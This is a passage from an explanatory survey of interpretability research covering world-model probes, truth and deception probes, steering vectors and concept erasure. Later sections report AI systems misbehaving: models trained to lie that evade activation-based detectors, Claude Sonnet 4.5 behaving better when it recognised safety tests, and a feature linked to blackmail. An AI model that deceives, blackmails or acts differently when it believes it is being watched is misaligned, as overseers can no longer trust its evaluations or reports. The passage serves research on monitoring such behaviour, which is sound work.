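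To test whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations until the probe classified one square differently. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game can reach, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. This is strong evidence of a world model, because the model could not have learned associations between those boards and particular moves.

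Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the linear probes had failed because they were trained to predict the wrong feature. Their failure had seemed to count against the hypothesis that models represent features as directions. Othello-GPT plays both sides, and it represents each disc as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player whose turn it is. A black disc is "mine" on black's turns and "yours" on white's, so its colour depends on both the label and whose turn it is, and no weighted sum of the two can give the colour. With the new labels, linear probes were right 99.6% of the time, up from about 75%.

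Nanda and colleagues could also change the model's representation of the board by adding a single vector at each layer. Switching a disc from "yours" to "mine" this way left 0.10 errors per position, and erasing a disc left 0.02. A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a concept, since the model may use different categories from the researcher's.

Othello-GPT seems to use both its internal representation of the board and some shortcuts to predict legal moves. From about halfway through a game, its predictions often settled on the legal moves before the layer where the full board became readable. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few squares are empty. Editing the board representation still changed the predictions late in the game, so the model doesn't seem to rely on shortcuts alone.

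Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models, including versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy and found that the models had learned similar features. Goldstein and Levinstein, writing in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, argue against the objection that language models only memorise text and learn shallow shortcuts. Othello-GPT is a good counterexample to the claim that predicting the next token can never produce more than memorisation and shallow shortcuts. It is weaker evidence about ordinary language models, because a list of moves determines the Othello board completely, while text describes the world only partially and often wrongly.

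### Places and dates

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tested whether Llama 2 represents where places are in the world. They ran the names of tens of thousands of places through the model, recorded the residual stream at the last token of each name, and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude. They used the same method to predict the dates of historical figures, creative works and news headlines.

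The table shows the results for the 70-billion-parameter model. R² is the share of the variation in location or date that the probe predicted. The error for each item is the fraction of other items that the probe placed closer to that item's true location or date than it placed the item itself, so 0.5 is chance.

| Dataset | R² | Error, ordinary test | Error, whole block left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
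| World places | 0.911 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | 0.864 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | 0.359 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | 0.835 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.885 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| News headlines | 0.746 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The last column addresses an objection that Gurnee and Tegmark raised themselves. Suppose the model has a separate feature for each country but no map. A probe could learn to add 43 degrees of latitude for the Italian feature and 46 for the French one. It would give Rome and Milan the same latitude but still score well by putting every place near the middle of its country. The probe would have learned the geography from its training labels.

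A probe of this kind could not place a country that was missing from its training data. When Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time, the error more than doubled but stayed well below the level expected by chance. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. The team called this weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates and that the probe partly memorises how to convert them into latitude and longitude. The result doesn't rule out a hierarchy of regional features that cross national borders. Accuracy fell much less for dates when the team left out a whole century, decade or year.

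Evidence also suggests that the model uses its representation of dates. Gurnee and Tegmark found individual neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the probes. They set one of these neurons to different values while Llama-2-7B completed sentences saying that a famous song, film or book "was written in 19", and the predicted decade changed in all three cases. But the experiments don't show that the model reasons with its map, for example to work out which of two cities is closer to a third. Gurnee and Tegmark conjectured that the representations support a fuller model of cause and effect, but said they had not shown this.

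### Contrast-consistent search

Researchers can check a probe for latitude against an atlas. They may not be able to check a probe for truth in the cases where it would be most useful, when a model knows something that people don't. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, therefore looked for a method that used neither human labels nor the model's own answers. They relied on a logical property of truth, namely that a statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false. Their method is called *contrast-consistent search*:

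1. Turn each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and record the model's activations for both.
2. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" text and the average "No" activation from every "No" text, so that the probe can't just detect the last word.
3. Train a linear probe to give each text a probability of being true, by minimising the loss below.

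$$L = \left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

Here $x^+$ is the "Yes" text and $x^-$ is the "No" text, and training averages the loss over all pairs. The first term penalizes the two probabilities for not adding up to 1. The second pushes the smaller one towards zero, because otherwise the probe could minimize the first term by outputting 0.5 for every text.

| $p(x^+)$ | $p(x^-)$ | First term | Second term | Loss |
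|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The first two rows have the same loss but opposite answers, so the method can sort questions into two groups but doesn't show which group is "yes". Burns and colleagues scored the method using whichever assignment was more accurate, and described how one might choose between the two without labels.

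Across ten datasets and five models, the method was right 71.2% of the time on average. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, and a probe trained with labels gave 83.7%. In another test, the prompt began with wrongly answered questions meant to mislead the models. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy when asked directly fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's accuracy on that model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%.

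This seemed to separate what a model knows from what it says, but the evidence is limited. Burns and colleagues noted in a footnote that correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the effect rather than the false answers. They also did not test a model that was actively lying. And it was unclear how much the logical constraint contributed, because taking the direction along which the two texts in each pair differed most gave almost the same accuracy, 70.1%.

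### Probes trained on true and false statements

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) instead used labeled statements in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They reasoned that a model needs some notion of truth to predict text well, since a correction is more likely after "The sun orbits the Earth", for example, than after a true sentence. Their dataset had 6,084 statements on six topics, and they made most of the false ones by swapping in a value from another row of a table, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34".

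They trained a small nonlinear network on the activations for five topics and tested it on the sixth. Its average accuracy was 71% for Facebook's OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama-2-7B. Prompting OPT with a few labelled examples gave only 54%. Accuracy varied a lot by topic, and at its best layer OPT's classifier scored 81% on cities and 61% on animals. The title's reference to lying is misleading, since the statements were true or false regardless of what the model believed, and a model that repeats a false statement it believes isn't lying.

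Marks and Tegmark used simpler statements, whose truth the models almost certainly knew, and looked for a single direction that separated true from false across different topics and sentence structures. Their preferred direction was just the difference between two averages:

$$\theta = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, probes trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" were over 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. This accuracy is impressive because the two kinds of statements have almost nothing in common except that each statement is true or false.

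The team also checked whether the probes were detecting likely text rather than truth. For statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", truth and probability have a correlation of 0.85. Adding "not" changes the correlation to −0.63. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some of the datasets where truth and probability did not match. The models must therefore represent something related to truth beyond how plausible a text is.

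### From a truth direction to a belief

A direction that separates true statements from false ones shows what the model believes only if the direction tracks truth rather than something correlated with truth in the data. The model must also use the direction, and the direction must reflect the model's own view rather than that of a person it is imitating or describing.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested whether probes of the kinds developed by Burns and by Azaria tracked truth. Using a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model, they found that both kinds failed to generalise in very basic ways. For example, Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers failed on statements containing the word "not". A probe that had learned to detect close associations between words would fail like this. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated whether a sentence says that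 Paris is in France or that it isn't, so the probe would label both sentences true.

Marks and Tegmark's results suggest that some of the failures came from narrow training data and smaller models. In the early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction separating true from false statements about cities was opposite to the one for their negations. The two directions were at right angles further on and lined up in later layers. The directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" were also opposite in this model, but they lined up in the 70-billion-parameter one. Training probes on statements together with their opposites made them generalise better. But Marks and Tegmark acknowledged that they could not distinguish "true" from "commonly believed" using such simple statements.

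To test whether the models used the direction, they added it to the activations for false statements and subtracted it from those for true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding the best direction moved the answers for false statements 85% of the way to those for true statements, and subtracting it moved the answers for true statements 97% of the way to those for false ones. Directions found by logistic regression classified statements about as accurately but had much less effect on the answers, so a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to whether the model uses its direction. A direction trained to separate likely from unlikely text classified truth poorly, yet it moved the answers 70% and 54% of the way. An intervention can therefore change a model's answer without acting on a representation of truth.

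The hardest problem is to show that a direction reflects the model's own view. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the loss used in contrast-consistent search can't do this. Take any yes-or-no property $h$ of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of letters, and set

$$p(x^+) = h, \qquad p(x^-) = 1 - h$$

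The probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so the loss is zero. An arbitrary property can therefore minimize the loss as well as the truth does.

The proof shows that such probes exist but doesn't show that training will find them, so the team ran experiments. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about whether a movie review was positive. The accuracy of contrast-consistent search on Chinchilla fell to 50%, the same as chance, and many of the probes detected the added word perfectly. Two simpler unsupervised methods also detected the word.

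In a more realistic test, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert on movie reviews whose answers everyone copies, and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of each review. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another test, Alice answered questions about the topics of texts correctly except when the topic was a company. Almost half of the probes, which differed only in their random starting points, gave Alice's wrong answers about companies while doing well on other topics.

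The opinion experiment counts against the method because the probe didn't track the model's view of the review, but it is less decisive than it looks. If everyone copies Alice, her opinion is also the likely continuation of the text. Farquhar and colleagues also pointed out that the probe might only be detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt.

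In 2022, Burns had suggested that perhaps only a few features in a model behave like truth, in which case researchers could list them all and work out which one represents the model's knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues replied that there are probably many, because a model that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people. Each set of beliefs is about as consistent as the truth, so adding more logical constraints would not rule them out. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposed a change to the normalisation step for when another feature is more prominent than knowledge. This could help with words like "Banana", but it does not show whose beliefs the probe has found.

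Labels don't fully solve the problem either. They record what people think is true, so a probe trained on them may learn to detect what is widely accepted instead of what the model represents as true. It would then fail on the questions where the model's representation is more accurate than the accepted view. These problems don't show that models lack beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann reject the general arguments that models can't have beliefs, and point out that tracking the truth often helps a system achieve other goals. They consider whether models have beliefs a largely empirical question, which the existing probes had not answered.

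### Deception probes in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, researchers were training probes to detect deception directly. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes on activations from instructions to be honest or deceptive, then tested them on strategic deception in other settings. According to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), the probes had AUROC scores between 0.96 and 0.999, where 0.5 is chance. Running such a probe takes little compute and requires no change to the model.

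Later tests were much less favourable. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites an average score of 0.376 across four models that had gone through reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The probes were tested on material unlike their training data. Another team reported 0.374 for deception that researchers had prompted. A probe that could no longer distinguish honest from deceptive responses would score about 0.5. The lower scores mean that the probes tended to rate honest responses as more deceptive than deceptive ones.

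The paper's experiments suggest why this can happen. When a model does what it is asked and answers truthfully, the true answer is also the answer it is about to give, so a probe trained only on such cases can't tell the two apart. If the probe learns to detect the coming answer, it will be wrong whenever the model deceives. Probes trained only on compliant behaviour, as is usual, scored near zero at the final layer, while probes trained on a mixture of compliant and deceptive behaviour scored 1.000. The mixed-data probes reached this score even on a model that had learned from rewards to answer falsely every time, so the model still represented the truth.

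Mixed training data is harder to collect for a model that hides its deception, and different kinds of deception may need different probes. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that a single general-purpose probe improved AUROC by only 0.032. Choosing the best probe for each kind of deception improved it by 0.108, but they chose after seeing the results, so 0.108 is an upper limit unless the kind of deception is known in advance. The wording of the instructions used to train a probe accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance. Probes of this type also gave false alarms on honest responses.

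*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) gives four possible explanations for why near-perfect probes fail in new conditions. Deception may have a single direction that other features easily mask, or it may take up several dimensions, of which a linear probe captures only one. The probe may have learned a correlate of deception, such as the model's uncertainty, or its training data may have been too narrow. Natarajan and colleagues' results fit the explanation that deception takes up several dimensions, and those in *The Truth Was Never Gone* are a clear case of narrow training data.

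A probe for false statements would also miss deception that involves no falsehood. Someone who deleted a file yesterday can mislead a colleague by saying, truthfully, that they haven't touched it today. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some open models reliably deceive with misleading statements that aren't false. Detecting this requires knowing what the model is trying to make the listener believe, as well as what the model itself believes.

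Most of these studies prompt a model to deceive, and prompted deception may be easier to detect than deception learned in training. Cooney and Africa (2026) compared the two in *Did you lie?*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute. They first found that many existing models trained to lie did not clearly believe the opposite of what they said, which made earlier results on them hard to interpret. They then trained 13 lying models of their own and used the models' written reasoning and new tasks to check their hidden beliefs.

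When a prompt caused the lying, all four of Cooney and Africa's lie detectors worked better on more capable models, across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. On the 13 models trained to lie, every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse. Only a judge that read the model's written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The comparison favours this judge, because the team had selected models whose written reasoning showed their beliefs. Cooney and Africa concluded that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

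Asking the model is a surprisingly strong alternative to reading its activations. In 2025, Anthropic had models classify their own statements as true or false, which achieved an average AUROC of 0.82, even though the test included lies the models had been trained to tell. The team found it hard to clearly improve on this. But a model trying to hide its lies might not answer such questions honestly, so a method that works on activations is still needed.

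Role-play makes it difficult to say whether a model is lying. If a model plays a doctor from 1700 and recommends bloodletting, it may be lying, it may have temporarily changed its belief, or it may be acting with no intention to deceive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) treats this as an open problem and suggests testing whether detectors that work on role-play also work elsewhere. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that lie detectors fail on role-play. If the user asked for the performance, a detector that flags the doctor's advice as a lie has raised a false alarm, even if the model would normally advise against bloodletting.

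## Steering and representation engineering: changing behaviour through concept directions

Researchers can add a direction to a model's activations, as Marks and Tegmark did with truth, and see whether the model's output changes, whereas a probe for deception leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. They call a direction used this way a *steering vector*. In 2023, several groups steered models towards truthful answers, kinder language or constant talk of weddings, mostly without knowing how the models produced these. Their results became part of a debate over whether interpretability should start from high-level concepts or from small mechanisms.

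### Making a steering vector

Suppose a model's residual stream has only two dimensions, and a researcher wants the model to write more positively about films. The researcher runs two positive and two negative reviews through the model and records the stream at one layer.

| Reviews | Activations | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | (4, 1) and (6, 3) | (5, 2) |
| Negative | (0, 2) and (2, 0) | (1, 1) |

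The steering vector $v$ is the difference between the averages, (4, 1). Anything the two groups share, such as being English text about films, cancels out. In later runs, the researcher changes the stream $h$ at that layer to

$$h' = h + c\,v$$

where $c$ is the strength. If $h$ is (2, 3) and $c$ is 0.5, the result is (4, 3.5). Suppose the logit of "great" minus the logit of "awful" equals the first coordinate minus 3. Steering raises this from −1 to 1, so the odds go from 2.7 to 1 in favour of "awful" to 2.7 to 1 in favour of "great".

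The second coordinate of $v$ may have nothing to do with sentiment. If the positive reviews happened to be longer than the negative ones, the researcher is also adding a small length component to every run. Using more prompts and matching them closely makes this less likely.

A probe could use the same vector to score a review, but it wouldn't change the output. A prompt changes the output by adding text, whose effect depends on how the model interprets it. A word is also either in the prompt or not, while $c$ can take any value. Fine-tuning makes lasting changes to the weights through further training. Steering needs no training, but it requires access to the activations, which companies that sell models over the internet generally don't provide.

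### Love, hate and weddings

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, showed that one pair of prompts can be enough to steer a model. They subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the result to GPT-2 XL's residual stream. Given "I hate you because", the model normally continued with an insult, but with the vector added it continued with a declaration of love. A vector for weddings worked best at layer 6 and became less effective in later layers. At layer 6, it raised the share of completions containing wedding-related words from about 2% to over 90%.

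The team chose the most compelling of three completions for each published example, and also listed vectors that had failed. A 2024 revision of the paper included measurements on larger models. Steering reduced the average toxicity of text from OPT, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, from 0.134 to 0.112, but that of text from the newer LLaMA-3-8B only from 0.114 to 0.108. When OPT had to continue negative film reviews in a positive tone, it succeeded 56% of the time with steering and 45% without, but steering raised its disfluency score from 9.4 to 21.0. Prompting did worse than steering on these tests, but OPT had not been trained to follow instructions, so this is weak evidence about prompting a modern chatbot.

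Turner and colleagues also had a theoretical reason to think that steering could do things prompting can't. A model trained on writing by eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians may be capable of eloquent mathematics, but no prompt will produce any if the model correctly assigns such text a low probability. Steering might activate both abilities at once. The experiments on sentiment and toxicity did not test this idea.

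### Steering towards truthful answers

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, steered individual attention heads instead of the whole residual stream. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and proceeded as follows:

1. Train a probe on each head's output to tell true answers from false ones. The best probe was 83.3% accurate.
2. Select the 48 heads with the most accurate probes.
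3. For each of these heads, find the vector from the average activation for false answers to the average for true ones.
4. Add a multiple of this vector to the head's output at every token the model generates.

A model could answer every question truthfully by saying "I have no comment", so the main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. Steering raised this score from 32.5% to 65.1% for Alpaca, the model from the price-limit experiment. For Vicuna, another fine-tuned model, the share of truthful answers rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, but the main score rose only from 51.5% to 74.0%, which implies that the share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%.

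Steering raised the original LLaMA-7B's TruthfulQA score from 30.5% to 43.5%, but simply putting a few correctly answered questions in the prompt raised it to 49.5%. Doing both gave 51.4%. Steering also made the model worse at predicting ordinary web text, raising its loss from 2.16 to 2.48. The same vectors, reused without adjustment, improved accuracy on three other question sets by 1.5 to 4.7 percentage points, so their benefit was not specific to TruthfulQA.

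The choice of direction strongly affected the results. In a separate comparison, the difference between averages raised LLaMA-7B's score to 42.3%, compared with 34.8% for the probes' own directions and 31.2% for random directions. As with Marks and Tegmark's truth directions, the direction that classified statements well was not the best one for changing answers. Li and colleagues did not claim to understand what the intervention did inside the model.

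In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) named this kind of work and set out a broader programme for it. A 2025 survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, describes its two steps as "reading", which finds a concept's representation, and "control", which changes it. To read a concept, Zou and colleagues typically ran the model on pairs of texts that differed mainly in that concept, subtracted one text's activations from the other's, and took the direction along which these differences varied most. They applied this method to concepts including honesty, morality, emotion, risk and power-seeking.

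For control, they compared several methods on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. The table gives the accuracy of two Llama 2 chat models.

| Method | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.0% | 35.9% |
| A version of activation addition | 33.7% | 38.8% |
| Reading vector, the same for every question | 34.1% | 42.4% |
| Contrast vector, recomputed for each question | 47.9% | 54.0% |
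| Small added weight matrices, trained to imitate the contrast vector | 42.3% | 47.5% |

Computing a contrast vector meant running each question twice, once with an instruction to answer truthfully and once with an instruction to answer untruthfully, and subtracting the activations. This took over three times as much computation. The contrast vector gave the best result, but that result is weaker evidence for a general honesty direction than the fixed reading vector's, because the method in effect amplifies the difference an instruction makes to one particular question. The fixed reading vector improved accuracy by only 3 to 7 percentage points.

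Zou and colleagues also trained matrices added to a model to make it less immoral and less power-seeking in text-based games. The 7-billion-parameter model's immorality score fell from 100.2 to 93.5 and its power score from 106.2 to 100.0, while its game reward hardly changed.

### Vectors that stand for tasks

A vector can also make a model carry out a task. If a prompt lists pairs such as "hot: cold" and "big: small" and ends with "fast:", the model infers that it should give the opposite. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for where GPT-J represents the inferred task.

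They first recorded each attention head's average output at the end of such prompts. They then shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer showed a pattern, replaced one head's output with its recorded average, and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered. Ten of the model's 448 heads had the largest effects across many tasks. The sum of these ten heads' average outputs for one task is that task's *function vector*.

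Adding the function vector to a prompt that contained only the word "fast", with no examples, could make GPT-J give the word's opposite. Across six tasks, the vectors raised accuracy on such prompts from 5.5% to 57.5%. Adding the average of the whole residual stream raised it only to 9.5%, so selecting specific attention heads made a large difference. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, function vectors raised accuracy from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions the models could answer when given ten examples.

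The vector does more than directly promote likely answers. When the team converted the antonym vector into vocabulary scores, the top words included "negate" and "counterpart". A new vector built to match the original's 100 highest-scoring words reached only 4.8% accuracy, compared with 48.2% for the original. The vectors also stopped working when added at late layers, which suggests that they trigger a computation that later layers carry out.

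Some function vectors can be combined by arithmetic. To get the capital of the last country in a list, Todd and colleagues computed

$$v_{\text{last capital}} = v_{\text{last item}} + v_{\text{first capital}} - v_{\text{first item}}$$

This vector produced the correct answer 60% of the time, compared with 15% for a vector extracted from examples of the task and 32% for the model when it saw ten examples. The same arithmetic failed for translating the last word into French, where accuracy was 6%, compared with 45% from examples. Researchers still use the method. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026), for example, tries to extract a function vector for understanding negated sentences.

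### Concepts first or mechanisms first?

Zou and colleagues argued that researchers should study representations directly, without first reducing them to neurons and circuits. They drew on a debate in neuroscience between the "Sherringtonian" view, which explains thought by connections between individual neurons, and the "Hopfieldian" view, which explains it by patterns of activity across populations of neurons. They said the Sherringtonian view has explained simple mechanisms well but has had less success with complex thought. Even if psychology could in principle be derived from neurotransmitters, they wrote, that wouldn't make it a useful way to study psychology. They added that small changes to a complex system's mechanisms often have unexpected effects elsewhere, so safety engineers usually work from the top down.

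"Representation Engineering" also made the stronger claim that circuits probably can't fully explain neural networks, even in principle. As evidence, it cited some networks that keep working after researchers remove whole layers, and the work on self-repair in Chinchilla. The conclusion doesn't follow, because a circuit can include backup components, such as the backup heads in GPT-2.

In *Interpretability Dreams* (May 2023), Olah argued for the opposite approach, which starts by studying tiny pieces of a network. He admitted that this seems strange when the important questions concern the network's overall behaviour. But he argued that a researcher who starts with a plausible hypothesis can easily find illusory evidence for it, because a network contains many computations that correlate with almost any hypothesis.

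Olah's example was an image classifier that has a dog-head detector. The layers just before that detector have detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. A linear probe on one of these earlier layers can add up their outputs and predict accurately whether the picture contains a dog's head. A researcher would then report a dog-head feature in a layer that has detectors only for the parts.

Olah saw circuits as a foundation for checking claims like this one, much as mathematicians rarely work from axioms but can go back to them when a claim is in doubt. Once that foundation existed, he expected much of the exciting work in interpretability to happen at higher levels. Zou and colleagues also wanted research at both levels, so the two sides disagreed mainly about which should come first and how far to trust a concept found by top-down methods.

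A steering experiment probably wouldn't expose the mistake about dog heads. Adding the probe's direction would strengthen the snout, fur and eye detectors together. The next layers would combine them into a dog's head as usual, and the classifier would output "dog". Successful steering shows that later layers respond to a direction, but not that the model represents the concept as a single unit at that point. A better test would use a picture with a snout, fur and eyes in the wrong places, since the probe might still detect a dog's head while the real dog-head detector stayed inactive.

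The direction can still be used to get more dogs in the output, but using it to detect dogs could produce false alarms. Zou and colleagues ran into this problem with their indicator for immorality, which also responded to the words "use the gun" in harmless text. They acknowledged that the indicator might not track intent.

Olah was too optimistic when he wrote in the essay that mechanistic interpretability lets researchers determine whether statements about a network are true. Bottom-up research can also find illusory support for an explanation. Researchers later found small networks with several conflicting explanations that all scored perfectly, and circuits in language models that depended on choices in the analysis.

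Researchers can also use each approach to correct the other. The function vectors team started with a high-level idea, the task, but found the vectors by testing individual heads. In Anthropic's 2026 experiment, only one desperation feature had connections that suggested acting on desperation instead of discussing it, and that feature was the one that led to blackmail. The connections helped to identify the right feature, and steering then confirmed its effect.

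### Taking a concept away

Zou and colleagues proposed testing whether a direction predicts a concept, whether adding it changes the model's behaviour, and whether removing it harms performance. They ran these tests in Llama 2 on directions for *utility*, meaning how pleasant a situation is for the person in it. The direction from logistic regression predicted utility best, but adding it had almost no effect on the model's text. The difference between the activations for "Love" and "Hate" did well at both prediction and steering, but removing it hardly affected accuracy. The difference between the average activations for pleasant and unpleasant situations did best overall.

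The love-and-hate result is a reason for caution about steering in general, because a vector can change the model's behaviour even if the model doesn't need it. But removing one direction is also a weak test, since the same information may remain in other directions. *LEACE* (2023), by Nora Belrose and colleagues, provided a more thorough way to remove a concept.

Its main theorem is that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess, under the usual training losses, exactly when every group has the same average activation. To erase a concept, it is therefore enough to make the averages equal. LEACE does this with the smallest possible average squared change to the activations. For a concept with two values, its formula reduces to

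$$r(x) = x - \frac{v^T \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu)}{v^T \Sigma^{-1} v}\, v$$

Here $v$ is again the difference between the two averages, $\mu$ is the overall average, and $\Sigma$ describes how the activations vary together. Steering moves every activation the same distance along $v$, while LEACE moves each one a different distance. In the film example, LEACE moves the positive reviews to about (3.2, 0.8) and (2.8, 2.2) and the negative ones to about (2.7, 2.7) and (3.3, 0.3), so both groups now average (3, 1.5).

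The team used LEACE to remove gender from BERT's representations of short biographies. Linear classifiers could then predict a person's gender no better than guessing, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084.

They also erased information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from every layer of several language models. LLaMA-7B's loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. This is good evidence that the model depends on that information. An older erasure method raised the loss to 3.24 because it also damaged other information, so a researcher who used only that method would have overestimated the effect.

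Making two groups' averages equal doesn't remove all the information that distinguishes them. Suppose a number is always 0 for one group, while for the other it is 1 three quarters of the time and −3 otherwise. Both groups average 0, yet a nonlinear classifier can separate them perfectly. Even ranking people by the number puts a random member of the second group above one of the first 75% of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), which uses LEACE as its main erasure method, notes this limitation of ranking scores. A language model is nonlinear, so it could in principle still use a concept after LEACE has erased it.

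### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

By 2025, researchers had many ways to steer a model but no common test for comparing them with ordinary methods. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) introduced one and applied it to two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Prompting steered the models best and fine-tuning came second. Sparse autoencoders did worse than even simple baselines.

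*Steering LLMs?* (2026) partly rebuts the result for sparse autoencoders. It found that they could match LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning, if researchers chose and labelled the features properly. This strengthens the case for autoencoders, but their performance then depends on a selection step that can go wrong, as the two features for green showed.

Steering vectors have other practical problems. A fixed vector pushes every input in the same direction, whether or not that suits the text. If the strength is too low, nothing happens, and if it is too high, the output deteriorates. Directions found from a handful of examples can also be unstable. Zou and colleagues reported that a small fraction of their runs did much worse than average because the examples shared some superficial feature, which the method found instead of the intended concept.

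For everyday purposes, it usually makes sense to try prompting first. Steering is more useful when the problem is how the model responds to the prompt.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

If a model behaves well in a safety test because it suspects it is being tested, the result is weak evidence of how it will behave in use. Telling the model that the situation is real may not help, since a test could easily include the same sentence.

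Anthropic encountered this problem before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. The rate of misaligned behaviour in its existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, but the model's outputs often mentioned that it was being tested. The model's *System Card* (2025) describes Anthropic's evaluations, which for the first time included mechanistic interpretability methods.

The researchers looked for internal representations of being tested. According to *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, an article in the publication Transformer, some of these representations became active when the model read emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. The researcher Tim Hua says the team made some of its steering vectors from sparse autoencoder features and others by contrasting prompts that introduced a scenario as fictional with prompts that introduced it as real. The team then suppressed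 these directions while the model took the tests.

With the vectors subtracted, the model mentioned being tested much less often and behaved worse in some tests. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to roughly 8%, showing that the original figure was too low. The model was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models.

The 8% is harder to interpret as an estimate of real-world behaviour, because a vector made from "fictional" and "real" prompts may represent more than awareness of tests, and subtracting it could change the model's behaviour in other ways. The model made fewer remarks about testing, which suggests that the vectors did at least part of what the team intended. The team needed a direction that reduced the effect of the model recognising a test, and a reason to distrust the result obtained without steering. It could use this method without knowing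 how the model recognises a test. Anthropic has also inhibited representations of evaluation awareness when testing another Claude model.

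## Training dynamics: when and why mechanisms form

Most of the experiments described so far examined finished models. Researchers also study *checkpoints*, copies of a model's weights saved during training, to find out when a mechanism appears and what makes it form. The timing matters for safety because developers have little time to prepare for an ability that appears suddenly.

A measurement can change suddenly even when the model changes gradually. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) points out that accuracy counts only a model's top prediction. If training gradually moves the right token from 50,257th place to second, accuracy stays at zero, then jumps when the token reaches first place. In the paper's models, accuracy at continuing repeated sequences jumped later than the attention scores of the heads that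 do the copying. Conversely, a loss averaged over many thousands of tokens can hide a sudden change that affects only a few of them.

### The induction bump

Induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by copying what came next the first time, are the best-known case of a mechanism that forms abruptly. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) followed 34 transformers with up to 13 billion parameters through training. They measured *in-context learning*, the use of earlier text to predict later text, by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives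 the correct 50th.

Induction heads formed in the same window. The loss curve also had a small bump there, the only point in training where the fall in loss sped up instead of slowing down. The team compared the models' predictions for the opening of the first Harry Potter book before and after the change. Afterward, the models were better at completing "Dursleys" when the name came up again, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

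Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning in models of any size. They rated their own evidence as follows:

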